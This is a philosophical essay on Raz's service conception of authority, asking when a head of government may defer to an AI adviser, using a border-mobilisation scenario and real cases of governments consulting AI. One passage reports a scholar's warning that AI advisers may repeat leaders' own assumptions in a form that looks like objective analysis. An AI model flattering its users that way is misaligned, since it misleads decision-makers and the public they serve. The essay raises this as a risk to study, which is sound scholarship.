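# The service conception of authority and when leaders may defer to AI advisers

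## What is being asked when a leader defers to an AI adviser?

The service conception of authority is a theory of when one person may rightly tell another what to do. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. He argued that an authority exists to serve the people under it, and that it is legitimate when following it helps them act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgment would. Philosophers who study knowledge have a related debate about when to take an expert's word over one's own opinion. Both bear on a situation that is now nearly practical, in which a president or prime minister can consult an AI system whose judgment on some questions is more reliable than their own. If better guidance justifies authority, such a leader seems to have good reason to follow the system. But the constitution and, in a democracy, the voters gave the decision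 to the leader.

Here, the leader is whoever holds the office with authority to make decisions for a state. The AI adviser is a system that gives the leader assessments, forecasts or recommendations but has no legal power to decide.

Suppose a neighbouring country has moved troops up to the border and calls it an exercise. The leader can mobilise the reserves tonight or wait. Mobilising is expensive and may provoke the war the leader hopes to deter. If the leader waits and the neighbour attacks, the country will lose lives and territory in the first days. The AI adviser, which has a better record on such questions than the leader, reports that the neighbour is about to attack. The leader has dealt with the neighbour's government for years, has seen exercises like this one end quietly, and thinks no attack is coming. There is little time to find out more.

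The leader faces a question of fact (will a rival attack?) and a question of what to do (mobilise or wait?), and answering the first does not settle the second. A leader who thinks an attack unlikely may still mobilise, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than mobilising needlessly. Another may expect an attack but wait a day to let an ally mediate.

### Power, authority and advice

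An adviser can have power over a leader without having any authority. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) describes power over someone, at a minimum, as the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. This can be done by threatening them, changing their options or changing what they believe. An AI adviser that selects which satellite images the leader sees is well placed to change the leader's beliefs. Lazar thinks this power belongs to the people who built or installed the system if they keep effective control of it, in which case the system is a tool. But the system itself may exercise power if its behaviour comes from its own learning, at a speed and scale that those people cannot effectively control. Lazar thinks that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users, though he adds that this does not make them conscious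 or morally responsible. If the adviser is a tool, the leader at the border who follows it may be following the company or ministry that controls it.

Authority, unlike power, involves a claim of right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes de facto authority from legitimate authority. A state has de facto authority when people generally obey it because many of them believe it has the right to rule. It has legitimate authority only if that belief is true. A general who seizes the capital and wins the acceptance of most officials has de facto authority. Raz and most political philosophers are concerned with whether such authority is also legitimate.

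The weakest form of legitimate authority is a liberty to issue and enforce orders, which leaves open whether anyone has a duty to comply. Practical authority is a stronger form, the power to give others duties, and so reasons to act, by issuing directives. When a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a new duty. Most theorists hold that this duty is "content-independent", meaning that it comes from who issued the rule, so drivers would also have had a duty to obey a limit of 50.

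An epistemic authority, also called a theoretical authority, is a source whose judgement is a reason to believe something because the source is better placed to know. A doctor's diagnosis, for example, gives the patient a reason to believe that he has pneumonia, but it does not put him under a duty to her. An AI adviser with a good record is most naturally a candidate for epistemic authority, and much of the argument is about whether this could also give it practical authority. A few philosophers, including Heidi Hurd, think practical authority is incoherent and treat governments as, at best, epistemic authorities about duties that people already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hurd's view but sets it aside. If these philosophers were right, an AI adviser that knew enough about those duties could have the only kind of authority that governments have ever had.

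In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguished commands from counsel, or advice, and observed that the words "do this" can express either. He defined a command as saying "do this" with no reason beyond the speaker's will, and counsel as saying it with reasons drawn from the benefit to the listener. He concluded that nobody can be obliged to follow counsel, "because the hurt of not following it is his own".

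That reason fits a private person better than a head of government. If the leader at the border ignores a sound warning, most of the harm falls on soldiers and on the towns near the frontier. Hobbes could set this aside because his sovereign represents the whole commonwealth, so its loss counts as the sovereign's own. Anyone who does not accept that view has to ask whether a leader owes it to the public to take good advice, even though he or she owes the adviser nothing.

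Hobbes also wrote that counsel turns into a command when someone makes a covenant to follow it. A leader who promised parliament to act on every warning above a certain level would be in roughly that position, even if the system were still called an adviser. Hobbes held that whoever asks for counsel is the "author of it" and so cannot fairly punish the counsellor for what it contains. On this view, a leader who asked for the forecast would have trouble blaming the forecaster.

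### Deference and what resembles it

Deference means believing or doing something because another says so, without deciding the question on one's own view of the merits. The leader defers by mobilising because of the adviser's warning, even though the leader's own reading of the evidence still suggests otherwise.

Suppose instead that the leader consults the adviser, asks what lies behind the warning, sees that field hospitals and blood supplies have moved forward with the tanks, and comes to expect an attack. The leader gives the same order to mobilise, but now because of the hospitals. Hobbes had this kind of exchange in mind. He wanted counsellors to reason firmly and briefly, so that the person they advise is "truly and evidently informed", and he distrusted advice that rested on examples or on the authority of books. But he made an exception where infallible rules exist, as geometry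 supplies them for engines and buildings. There, he thought, all the experience in the world could not equal the counsel of someone who had learned the rule. No such rule exists for predicting an invasion. An AI adviser that is merely more reliable than the leader falls somewhere between Hobbes's two cases, so it is hard to say how the leader should treat it.

A leader delegates by handing the decision to someone or something else. If a standing instruction raised the reserves automatically whenever the system issued a warning, the leader would have nothing left to decide tonight, and the system would no longer be an adviser in the strict sense.

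Of these, obedience is the hardest to tell apart from deference by watching how someone behaves. Robert Paul Wolff, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that to obey someone is to do what he tells you because he tells you to. A leader who defers also acts on another's word, but treats it as the best available sign of what is true or what ought to be done, while someone who obeys treats it as binding. The leader could switch to another AI system without wronging the old one, but a soldier can't change commanders that way.

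These distinctions blur in practice. A leader who has followed every recommendation for three years has in effect delegated the decisions. A leader with ten minutes to decide may sincerely intend to consult the adviser but have nothing to consider except its conclusion. Deference can also be partial. A leader may accept the adviser's judgement that an attack is coming and still decide personally whether to mobilise.

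### Two relations

When critics complain that a leader who defers has "given up authority", they may be referring to the relation between the adviser and the leader or to the one between the leader and the public.

Suppose the leader defers to the adviser and signs the mobilisation order. The leader, who thought there would be no attack, has acted as if there would be one, and so has given up some independence of judgement. But the leader keeps the practical authority of the office. The reservists are legally required to report because the head of their government ordered it, and the order would bind them equally if it rested on a general's advice or a hunch.

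Conversely, a leader might question everything the adviser says and overrule it at will, yet still lose standing with the public. People might stop believing that they should obey orders from an office that uses a chatbot, and the leader would then lose de facto authority. Or people might keep obeying even though the leader has wronged them, if citizens have a claim to the judgement of the person they elected and nobody else's. Whether they have such a claim is disputed. On Raz's account, what matters is how well the public conforms to the reasons that apply to it, which could count in favour of a leader who defers and against one who rejects better advice out of pride.

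### Governments that already take AI advice

The most formal arrangement is in the United Arab Emirates. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the system would support decision-making, analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice. In September 2026 the cabinet approved a fuller version, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter before the cabinet and make recommendations based on approved sources.

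So far this is advice, but at the same meeting the cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions "within a governed framework", with support from the AI Advisor and from agentic AI, software that carries out tasks of several steps by itself. The government did not specify which of those steps a minister must take in person, so it is unclear whether the arrangement is still consultation or has become partial delegation. Both descriptions are the government's own and give no evidence of how good the recommendations are. Albania went further in its choice of title, calling its system Diella an "AI Minister" for public procurement. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* mentions Diella as a visible case.

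Other leaders have used commercial chatbots. Ulf Kristersson, as Sweden's prime minister, told a newspaper in August 2025 that he often turned to ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a "second opinion", asking what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. His press secretary called the tools a sounding board and said that no security-sensitive information went into them. Critics replied that Swedes had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT (Min 2025, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). By his own description, Kristersson was consulting the chatbots. But the critics' objection was about his relation to the voters, so his account of how he used the chatbots could not fully answer it.

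A similar dispute arose in South Korea in October 2026. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of two new investigation and prosecution agencies to attend cabinet meetings, and opponents objected that this would compromise the agencies' independence. Lee replied with a post headed "I asked Gemini" that set out answers from Google's chatbot. Opposition politicians put their own questions to Gemini and got warnings about independence, as Yi (2026) recounts in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*. One of them accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question"; another asked why the country should not replace the president with Gemini. Lee's office said that he had only checked facts about the law. The post, whose Korean text appears in UDN's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯* (2026), cites articles of the constitution and of the Government Organization Act. But it also dismisses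 the opposing view as sophistry, which goes beyond checking facts about the law.

Lee said that he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics were wrong. If so, he did not defer to it but used its standing with the public to back a view he already held. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns of a less deliberate version, in which AI repeats leaders' own assumptions in a form that looks like objective analysis. A leader would then wrongly believe that an independent source had confirmed the decision.

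The closest parallels to the border case are in the American military. The Maven Smart System, a government-owned platform that Palantir developed, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps to support commanders' decisions. Its users, who include the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, can identify targets and weigh possible responses in it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), or about one every three minutes. Many people work on targets in parallel, so the pace alone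 does not show how closely anyone checked each one, but it suggests that there may be little time for consulting in the full sense.

Some of the military tools summarise information without recommending anything. During the same campaign, staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built one that gives their commander a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds, and another that picks out and summarises the State Department cables likely to affect the command's work. The command's chief data and AI officer says the first replaced a task that used to take staff hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, but nobody outside the command has confirmed the saving. A commander who reads only the summary still defers to the software about what was worth knowing, and may not notice doing so.

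## When is an authority legitimate on the service conception?

If the leader at the border ought to follow the AI adviser, it is presumably because the adviser is better at judging whether an attack is coming. Raz built a theory of authority on a similar thought, although he had governments in mind, not their advisers. He gave the full account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he answered critics who thought he had overlooked a special bond between governments and the people they govern. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls Raz's theory the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority.

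### The arbitrator

Raz explains the theory with the example of an arbitrator. Suppose two neighbours disagree about who should pay to rebuild the wall between their gardens. One blames the other's tree, and the tree's owner blames the builder. They agree to let an arbitrator decide, and he rules that the tree's owner must pay two-thirds.

The arbitrator's ruling is itself a new reason for the neighbours to pay. But it also sums up the reasons they had before, because his job was to weigh the tree against the builder's poor work. Raz writes, in a passage Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, that the decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". If the owner of the tree says that the builder was careless and offers to pay half, he has misunderstood what he agreed to. The arbitrator already allowed for the builder's carelessness when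 he set the owner's share at two-thirds. Weighing it again alongside the ruling counts it twice and defeats the purpose of going to an arbitrator.

Raz draws two of his main claims from cases like this. The dependence thesis is that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people they address. An arbitrator who ruled for whichever neighbour might hire him again would violate it. The pre-emption thesis is that a legitimate directive replaces those reasons in the subject's decision rather than being added to them.

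The dependence thesis is about how authorities ought to decide, and they can try to follow it and still make mistakes. If an honest arbitrator misjudges the wall, the ruling is still binding. Raz wrote that "even legitimate authorities make mistakes. In such cases we should conform with the directive", a passage Quigley (2023) emphasizes in *Against Deference to Authority*.

These reasons need not be selfish, or even known to the person who has them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citizens already have a reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, and tax law specifies how much that is. Raz thought that reasons are facts. If there is a gas leak, people in the building have a reason to leave whether or not they can smell it, and a fire officer who orders them out serves that reason even if they would rather stay. An authority can therefore serve people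 in Raz's sense without doing what they want.

### Exclusionary reasons

Pre-emption depends on a distinction between two levels of reasons. Rain is a reason to take an umbrella, and the nuisance of carrying it is a reason to leave it at home. Raz calls these first-order reasons. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on other reasons, and an exclusionary reason is a second-order reason not to act on certain first-order ones. Raz thought people relied on exclusionary reasons all the time. Moore writes in *Requiem for a Concept* that Raz later described this claim as "the only novel thesis" of his book *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975).

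Hurd, in *Challenging Authority* (1991), uses the example of a boy deciding whether to take his umbrella to show how a command differs from advice and from a request. If a good forecaster tells him to take it, he learns that it will probably rain. The rain is his reason to take the umbrella, and would have been even if the forecaster had said nothing. If a friend asks him to take it, he also has the friend's wish to consider, along with the weather and the nuisance of carrying it. A mother who says "because I told you to" wants her order to settle the matter, so that he no longer acts on the nuisance at all.

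In Raz's terms, the mother claims to give her son both a reason to take the umbrella and an exclusionary reason not to act on his reasons against taking it. He calls this combination a pre-emptive or "protected" reason, and thinks duties in general have this structure.

Exclusion restricts the reasons people act on, not what they think. The owner of the tree may still believe the arbitrator was wrong, and may say so, as long as he pays. Exclusion can also be narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager whose instructions settle how staff do their work. An employee who thinks another method would be quicker should not act on that opinion, but one who sees that the task is dangerous or immoral may refuse, because the manager's authority does not cover those reasons.

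### The test of legitimacy

The arbitrator has authority partly because the neighbours agreed to accept his ruling. Most people never agreed to be governed, so Raz needed another test. According to his normal justification condition, an authority is legitimate over someone if they are likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by judging those reasons directly. The condition compares these two policies over a range of cases. A patient who always follows the drug regulator will sometimes miss a medicine that would have helped, but she may still do better overall than if she judged each medicine herself.

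Consent plays only a small part in legitimacy. Raz allowed that people's consent to a government, or their respect for it, can make the government legitimate if it only just fails the condition, but not if it fails badly.

Raz also added an independence condition, under which authority is justified only where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself. Suppose government psychologists could direct a man called Alf to better friendships than he would choose himself. Following them would satisfy the normal justification condition, but it is better for Alf to choose his own friends, even if he chooses badly. Raz explains that autonomous people partly create their own moral world by choosing projects and relationships that give them new reasons. A friendship assigned by officials would lack much of what makes friendship valuable.

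The decision whether to mobilise is different because a bad choice mostly harms other people. Any reason for the leader to decide personally must therefore come from what the leader owes to others.

Some critics think the condition omits something essential to authority. Stephen Darwall objects that a financial adviser who knows best still has no standing to demand that clients obey, and *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the condition does not capture what makes a democratic government legitimate.

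### Person by person, matter by matter

The normal justification condition compares an authority with a particular person on a particular matter, so an authority can be legitimate for one person and not for another. Raz's example is a pharmacologist. If she has a rare illness and is deciding whether to take a banned drug for it, she is likely to do better by relying on her own knowledge than by following the drug laws, so the laws have no authority over her on that question. They do have authority over her neighbour, who knows nothing about drugs, and the rules on electrical wiring may bind her as much as him.

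Governments claim much more than this. They usually claim authority over everyone in their territory and on any matter they choose to regulate. In *El problema de la autoridad*, the Spanish translation of his 2006 article, Raz accepts that political authorities probably have less authority than many, perhaps all, of them claim, and that he then has to explain why so many people are mistaken about it.

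The same reasoning applies to a leader's deference. An AI adviser may judge troop movements better than a prime minister who is a former paediatrician, but no better than her successor, a former army commander. If better judgement is what justifies deference, an election could change whether the head of government ought to defer, even if the AI stays the same.

Traffic law is different because the pharmacologist has to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else, however much she knows. What she ought to do depends on what other drivers will do. Many problems of government are like this. People need to pay into the same fund or observe the same curfew, and several arrangements might have worked equally well if everyone had kept to one. Raz said the ability to secure coordination was a major factor in the legitimacy of political authorities, if not the main one. A legislature can secure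 coordination even when it is no wiser than the citizens.

But Raz thought that coordination still requires judgement, since somebody has to recognise when a common scheme is worth having. He wrote that he knew the limits of his own understanding and the danger of bias and weak resolve. Another person or an organisation might therefore be better able to judge when he had enough reason to join in.

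Quigley argues that coordination cannot justify authority by itself. A tyrant can coordinate people through fear, and a state with a strong enough ideology can get its citizens to cooperate freely for evil ends, but neither has legitimate authority. Coordination also benefits everyone, so it cannot explain why authority, on Raz's account, varies from person to person. The point about tyrants seems too quick. A theory that justifies authority piece by piece can allow a tyranny to have authority over traffic and almost nothing else, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the same about Nazi Germany. But Quigley is right that much of the justification has to depend on the authority's claim to know better.

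The leader's public order brings the reservists together, so an adviser that speaks only to the leader does not coordinate anyone. Any claim the adviser has to authority over the leader must therefore come from the quality of its judgement.

### Wolff's objection

Robert Paul Wolff thought that no claim to authority could create a duty to obey. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), he argued that every rational person has an inviolable duty to act on their own moral assessment of each action. Obedience, as he defined it, violates that duty. He did not object to doing what the law requires if one has judged it right. If he was correct, even a perfectly just state has no right to be obeyed. Other philosophical anarchists accept that people could bind themselves by consenting to a government, but Wolff ruled that out too.

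On the service conception, one can reply to Wolff that insisting on one's own judgement is sometimes wrong. If a driver knows that the speed limit is a better guide to a safe speed than his own judgement, then driving as he sees fit endangers other people for the sake of his independence. This reply can be read either as denying that Wolff's duty exists or as accepting the duty but allowing exceptions to it.

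On one reading, a person who accepts an authority still has a duty to act on her own judgement. She can look at the authority's record, conclude that she will do better by following it, and decide to stop judging each case for herself. In doing so, she exercises her judgement about whom to follow. Several of Raz's remarks support this reading. In 1979 he wrote that reason never justifies abandoning one's right and duty to act on one's judgement of what ought to be done, all things considered. He thought authority was compatible with this because exclusionary reasons are among the things to consider. In 2006 he added that in following an authority "it is one's own judgment which directs one to recognize the authority of another".

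On this reading, someone has authority only over people who can recognise it, and Raz accepted in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable". Placani (2021) doubts that this requirement can realistically be met.

The other reading rejects Wolff's duty. On this reading, an authority is legitimate if following it reliably leads people to do what they have reason to do, even if they have not reflected on the authority or do not believe in it. Raz distinguished conforming to a reason, which means acting as it requires, from complying with it, which means acting that way because of it. Someone who pays her taxes out of habit conforms to her reason to support hospitals without thinking about hospitals.

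Raz's writing also supports this. Kirby points to an essay on political disagreement in which Raz describes Nazis and religious extremists as "the people we need a government to control". Such people are unlikely to agree that a liberal government is legitimate, but Raz thought it had authority over them anyway. In another essay, he described governments as telling their subjects that the laws bind them whether or not they agree.

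Kirby concludes that Raz cannot hold both that authority always preserves people's reliance on their own judgement and that it binds those who sincerely judge it illegitimate. Raz tried to reconcile the two by saying that people of normal capacities could "in principle" come to understand the justification. Kirby tests this by supposing that the libertarian Robert Nozick's political theory were true, and that the egalitarian John Rawls studied it carefully and remained unconvinced. It is hard to see what it would mean for Rawls to be capable in principle of accepting the theory, except that he would have accepted it if he had been a different person.

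Kirby's criticism seems right, and neither reading fully answers Wolff. If authority depends on the subject's own judgement, it fails to bind many of the people governments most need to restrain. If it doesn't depend on that judgement, it can bind them, but then Raz has denied Wolff's premise and needs a further argument for why results matter more than judging for oneself. Conformity alone would also be a strange basis for authority, since threats and manipulation can produce it.

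The choice between the readings has practical consequences for a leader. Suppose a leader studies the adviser's past warnings, finds them more accurate than the cabinet's, and decides to follow them. On the first reading, this leader has judged well and given up nothing that Wolff should have wanted to keep. A second leader inherits the same adviser from a predecessor and follows it because the staff always have. This leader makes the same good decisions, so if only conformity counts, there is nothing to object to. But the second leader was lucky that the predecessor chose a good system, and would have followed a bad one just as readily.

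### Hurd's charge of irrationality

Hurd thinks that Wolff's moral complaint rests on a more basic one about rationality. She imagines a driver at a red light at two in the morning, when the road is empty and visibility is perfect. The driver has good reasons to go and only the light as a reason to stay. Hurd asks how it can be rational to wait because of the light if it is rational to act on the balance of reasons as one sees it.

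Raz answers that what a person ought to do all things considered is not always what the first-order reasons favour, because there may also be exclusionary reasons. He and fellow legal philosopher Leslie Green defend this with the case of an exhausted investor. At the end of a long day, someone offers her a complicated deal with large benefits and some worrying risks, and she has to answer before midnight. She works through it and it looks good, but she knows she makes mistakes when tired, so she turns it down. Raz takes her tiredness to be an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on the merits as they appear to her.

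Hurd disagrees. She takes the investor's tiredness as evidence that the investor has probably made a mistake. This gives the investor a reason to believe that the deal is worse than it looks, and if it is worse, she should turn it down on its merits. She has become less sure what her reasons are, but she has not excluded any of them. Hurd also considers promises, since someone who promises to look after his mother is not supposed to stop when the task becomes tedious. But a philosopher who doubts that it is rational to obey commands against the balance of reasons will have the same doubt about keeping promises, so promises cannot settle the matter. Hurd therefore rejects practical authority altogether.

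Her account of the investor is persuasive, and it makes a small practical difference. If tiredness is evidence rather than a reason to disregard an offer's merits, the investor could still be right to accept an extraordinary offer at midnight, because even a tired person can see that some deals are good. Disregarding the merits would rule this out, unless there were an exception for such offers.

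Coordination does not seem to give Raz a better case, even though an authority that coordinates people does more than report reasons they already have. Once a government has told everyone to keep left, drivers have a new reason to keep left, which is that the other drivers will be on the left. But a driver can weigh that like any other fact about the road. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green and Raz themselves have argued that contributing to a valuable common effort gives people an ordinary reason, which competes with their other reasons and does not exclude them.

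A better defence starts from the drawbacks of deliberating. The driver at the red light has to decide how to treat red lights in general, as well as what to do tonight. Drivers who judge each junction for themselves will usually be right, but some of them will be drunk, or hurrying, or will fail to see a cyclist without lights. A driver who never considers going through will waste a few minutes a year and avoid those mistakes. Raz's main reply to the charge of irrationality is along these lines. He would have people disobey when a command is clearly mistaken and otherwise follow it without reopening the question. This shows that a policy of not deliberating can be rational, but not that the reasons against stopping have gone away.

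### Habit in place of exclusion

Quigley accepts that nobody can deliberate about everything, but argues that Raz chose the wrong policy for limiting deliberation. The problem comes from holding both that authority varies from case to case and that it excludes deliberation. A person has to know whether an authority has authority over her before she can stop deliberating, and in many cases she can find out only by deliberating.

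Suppose that during a pandemic a government bans travel between districts. Waivers are slow, for good reasons. A woman's relative lives a few streets away, just over a district boundary. He has a serious illness unrelated to the pandemic and can't get proper care for it, but she could look after him. She is not an expert on epidemics, so she has no exemption like the pharmacologist's, and she would generally do better by following the travel rules than by judging them for herself. On Raz's account she should apparently stay at home, though most people would think she should go.

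She has some special information about one application of the law, which Quigley calls "accidental expertise". Laws have to be simple enough for everyone to follow, so they will be wrong in some cases that the people involved can recognise. Nobody can list those cases in advance.

Ordinary people can also notice that an authority is contradicting itself. In early 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised that masks were useful only for medical workers and for people who had, or thought they had, the coronavirus. The agency apparently said this because it feared a shortage. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical credentials, argued in the *New York Times* that the advice did not make sense, and the agency reversed it the following month. Quigley adds that this was no reason to distrust the agency about vaccines.

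Raz's exception for clear mistakes covers neither case well. Quigley points out that many errors fall between the obvious and the undetectable, and are merely "suspicious". A bomber pilot late in a war may have good general grounds to trust his commanders about targets. But if they order him to destroy a city when the enemy is already close to defeat, he surely ought to think about whether to obey. An exception for emergencies would not solve this, because he would have to judge whether this was an emergency, which is the kind of judgement he was supposed to leave to his superiors.

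Raz considered a compromise in which people discount their own judgement. Someone who knew he was biased might, for example, treat the authority's reasons as 20 per cent stronger than they seemed to him, and disobey only if his own reasons still outweighed them. Raz objected that he would make mistakes at his usual rate whenever he still disagreed. To illustrate the objection, suppose a subject is right about seven yes-or-no questions in ten and an authority is right about nine in ten, with their errors unrelated. Out of 100 questions they will disagree on 34, and the authority will be right about 27 of those. The subject gains by overruling the authority only if he can identify questions among the 34 on which he is more likely to be right than wrong.

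Raz assumed that a person subject to an authority has no further information to help him find its mistakes. Quigley replies that people often do have such information. The woman near the boundary knows how ill her relative is and how short the walk would be, and the officials who drew the map did not. Someone in her position could guard against bias by adopting a rule of disobeying only when she is, say, more than 75 per cent confident that the authority is mistaken.

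Quigley proposes a habit of obeying the law to avoid that much calculation every time. A habit is automatic, like an instinct, but it can be trained. People with this habit would follow a legitimate government's rules without thinking, but would stop and think when something seemed wrong. Experienced drivers similarly drive home while thinking about dinner but still notice a child near the kerb. The habit saves effort and reduces the influence of bias, as exclusion was meant to, and nobody has to work out the limits of an authority's domain beforehand. Once people start to deliberate, they may consider everything, including their reasons for trusting the authority.

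Quigley acknowledges that an authority whose commands stop settling the matter whenever they look suspicious may not be an authority in Raz's sense, and leaves open whether the proposal revises the idea of authority or abandons it. The proposal also depends on people becoming suspicious at the right moments. Someone who finds a rule suspicious whenever it is inconvenient will obey only when obeying is convenient. Quigley answers that bias bad enough to defeat the habit would also distort people's judgement of where their own expertise lies, and Raz's account relies on that judgement. This is a fair reply to Raz, but it doesn't show that the habit will work for people who are badly biased.

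On the narrower question of how to follow an authority that usually knows better, Quigley has the stronger argument. The habit keeps most of what Raz wanted from exclusion, and it does not require the woman to stay at home. It also suits the leader at the border. Suppose the leader usually acts on the adviser's warnings, but an hour before this one, the neighbouring country's foreign minister telephoned privately and offered to withdraw the troops. The adviser has no record of the call. The leader can see that this warning should be reconsidered without being a better judge of invasions than the adviser. But the minister may have been lying, and the leader is likely to give the call too much weight, having never believed in the attack.

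## Does knowing better give an adviser authority, and could an AI system have it?

The case for giving an AI adviser authority over a leader is that the AI knows better. Darwall uses the example of a financial adviser to test whether knowing better is enough to give an adviser authority.

### The client and the expert

*Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) quotes an example in which Darwall imagines saving for his retirement, and reconstructs Raz's answer to it. Darwall has good reason to provide for his old age, and a financial expert would invest his money better than he would. He would do best to follow her instructions without comparing them with his own ideas, and he has no strong reason to choose for himself, so the normal justification condition seems to be satisfied. Yet if he buys a different fund, he may be foolish, but he has not wronged the expert, who can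 advise him but has no standing to order him to follow her advice.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that the benefits of following someone can never establish authority of any kind. People who have authority over others can hold them accountable for complying, and Darwall calls the benefits "reasons of the wrong kind" for showing that someone can do this. Similarly, a patient may recover sooner if she believes that she will recover, but the benefit of believing it is not evidence that she will.

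The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this argument hasty. On Raz's account, if following an expert gives someone a pre-emptive reason that applies whatever they want, they really have a duty. Raz did not claim that people should merely act as if they had one.

Another of Darwall's examples is closer to AI. A sleeper sets an alarm clock that plays a recorded voice: "You must get out of bed now!" He does better if he treats this as an order, but Darwall thinks that neither the clock nor a person hired to stand by the bed and give the same order would have authority over him. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, disagree. They think that a life coach whom the sleeper has hired to improve his discipline does have authority to order him up at seven, although nobody would blame him morally for staying in bed. They see no reason to deny the same authority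 to a reliable clock.

If they are right, an AI adviser could clearly have practical authority. But they reach this result by using "practical authority" very broadly, for anything with authority over action rather than belief. They count a stranger's shout that the ice is giving way as authoritative. Most people would call it a good warning, like the forecast in Hurd's umbrella example, and not an order. The leader needs to know whether the AI adviser's word is ever more than such a warning.

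### How Raz answered

Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority over Darwall, but he denied that this refutes the service conception.

He answered partly by separating the power to impose duties from the right to be obeyed. Suppose a warden puts up a sign closing a path in a nature reserve. Walkers have a duty to keep off the path, but they need not owe it to the warden. So the expert may have the power to give Darwall duties even if she has no claim against him. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz replied that it seems just as odd to say Darwall has a duty to buy the fund, even if he owes it to nobody. Hershovitz seems right, because a client who picks another fund hasn't broken any rule, as a walker who takes the closed path has, even if the warden doesn't mind.

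Another answer is that the expert's advice depends on a goal that Darwall is free to give up. She knows which pension fund he should choose if he wants one. He could decide to spend the money on travel instead, and she would need to know much more about his life to tell him that he must invest.

The independence condition offers a third answer. A friend may know which present my mother would like best, but it may matter more that I choose it myself. The same could be true of running my own finances. Darwall tried to block this reply by stipulating that he has no sufficient reason to choose for himself. He used the same stipulation for a cooking teacher Raz had discussed. Darwall thinks that even if a student wants only to cook as well as possible, the teacher has no authority to demand that the student follow the recipe.

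### A leader cannot give up the goal

These answers work less well for the leader at the border. A client may stop caring about his pension, but protecting the public from invasion is a duty of the leader's office, so the adviser's recommendation does not depend on an optional goal. The independence condition could still protect the leader's judgement, but only if the public has some claim to that judgement.

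Hershovitz's objection is also weaker for leaders. It is odd to say that a client has a duty to buy a fund, but natural to say that a leader who receives a well-founded warning has a duty to mobilise. The service conception therefore seems to imply that superior AI advice binds the leader, at least where acting correctly matters more than deciding in person.

Suppose the government runs two systems, each with a better record than the leader. One recommends mobilising tonight and the other recommends waiting. Both meet Raz's condition, because the leader would do better by following either one than by judging alone. If that gave them both practical authority, the leader would have a duty to mobilise and a duty to wait. If they only give advice, the leader has conflicting evidence, which is an ordinary problem for governments.

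A leader who ignores a sound warning can do wrong without disobeying the adviser. Similarly, a doctor who ignores a reliable blood test wrongs her patient but does not disobey the machine that analysed the blood. She already had a duty of care to the patient, and the test result helps to show what that duty requires. The leader likewise has a duty to protect the public before any warning arrives, and the warning changes what the leader must do to fulfil it.

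Raz had another reply to Darwall that would give the same result. Once Darwall believes the expert, he too knows which fund to buy, so she no longer knows better than he does. Knowing better makes her an epistemic authority, but once she has passed on her conclusion, she has nothing left to command. McBride takes this reply to rest on Raz's requirement that authorities be knowable and on a further principle that an instruction does not satisfy the normal justification condition if, once it has been given, both parties know the same thing about the matter. Traffic law is different because driving on the left was not the right thing to do until the legislature chose it.

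On this reply, a leader who accepts the warning knows what the adviser knows about whether to mobilise, so the adviser has no practical authority. But the leader at the border still doubts that an attack is coming. A leader who could not shake off this doubt would do better by following the adviser than by acting on the doubt. The adviser would then have authority only over leaders who stubbornly disbelieved the warning. Raz could answer that these leaders ought to have believed it, and that a person's unreasonable disbelief should not give anyone else authority. This answer is sensible, but it appears to undermine some of his own examples. A drug regulator's authority to ban a dangerous medicine also rests mainly on knowing better. The ban would have no practical authority over a patient who believes the regulator, unless it did more than report the danger.

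Raz's wider theory offers a way to avoid this problem while giving up less. A normative power is an ability to change people's duties or rights by some recognised procedure, such as making a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Raz the view that someone has such a power only if it is valuable for them to have it and nothing defeats that value. It also reports an objection that the philosopher David Enoch credits to Richard Healey. The objection is that even if it is valuable for people to do what an authority directs, it does not follow that it is valuable for the authority to have power over their duties.

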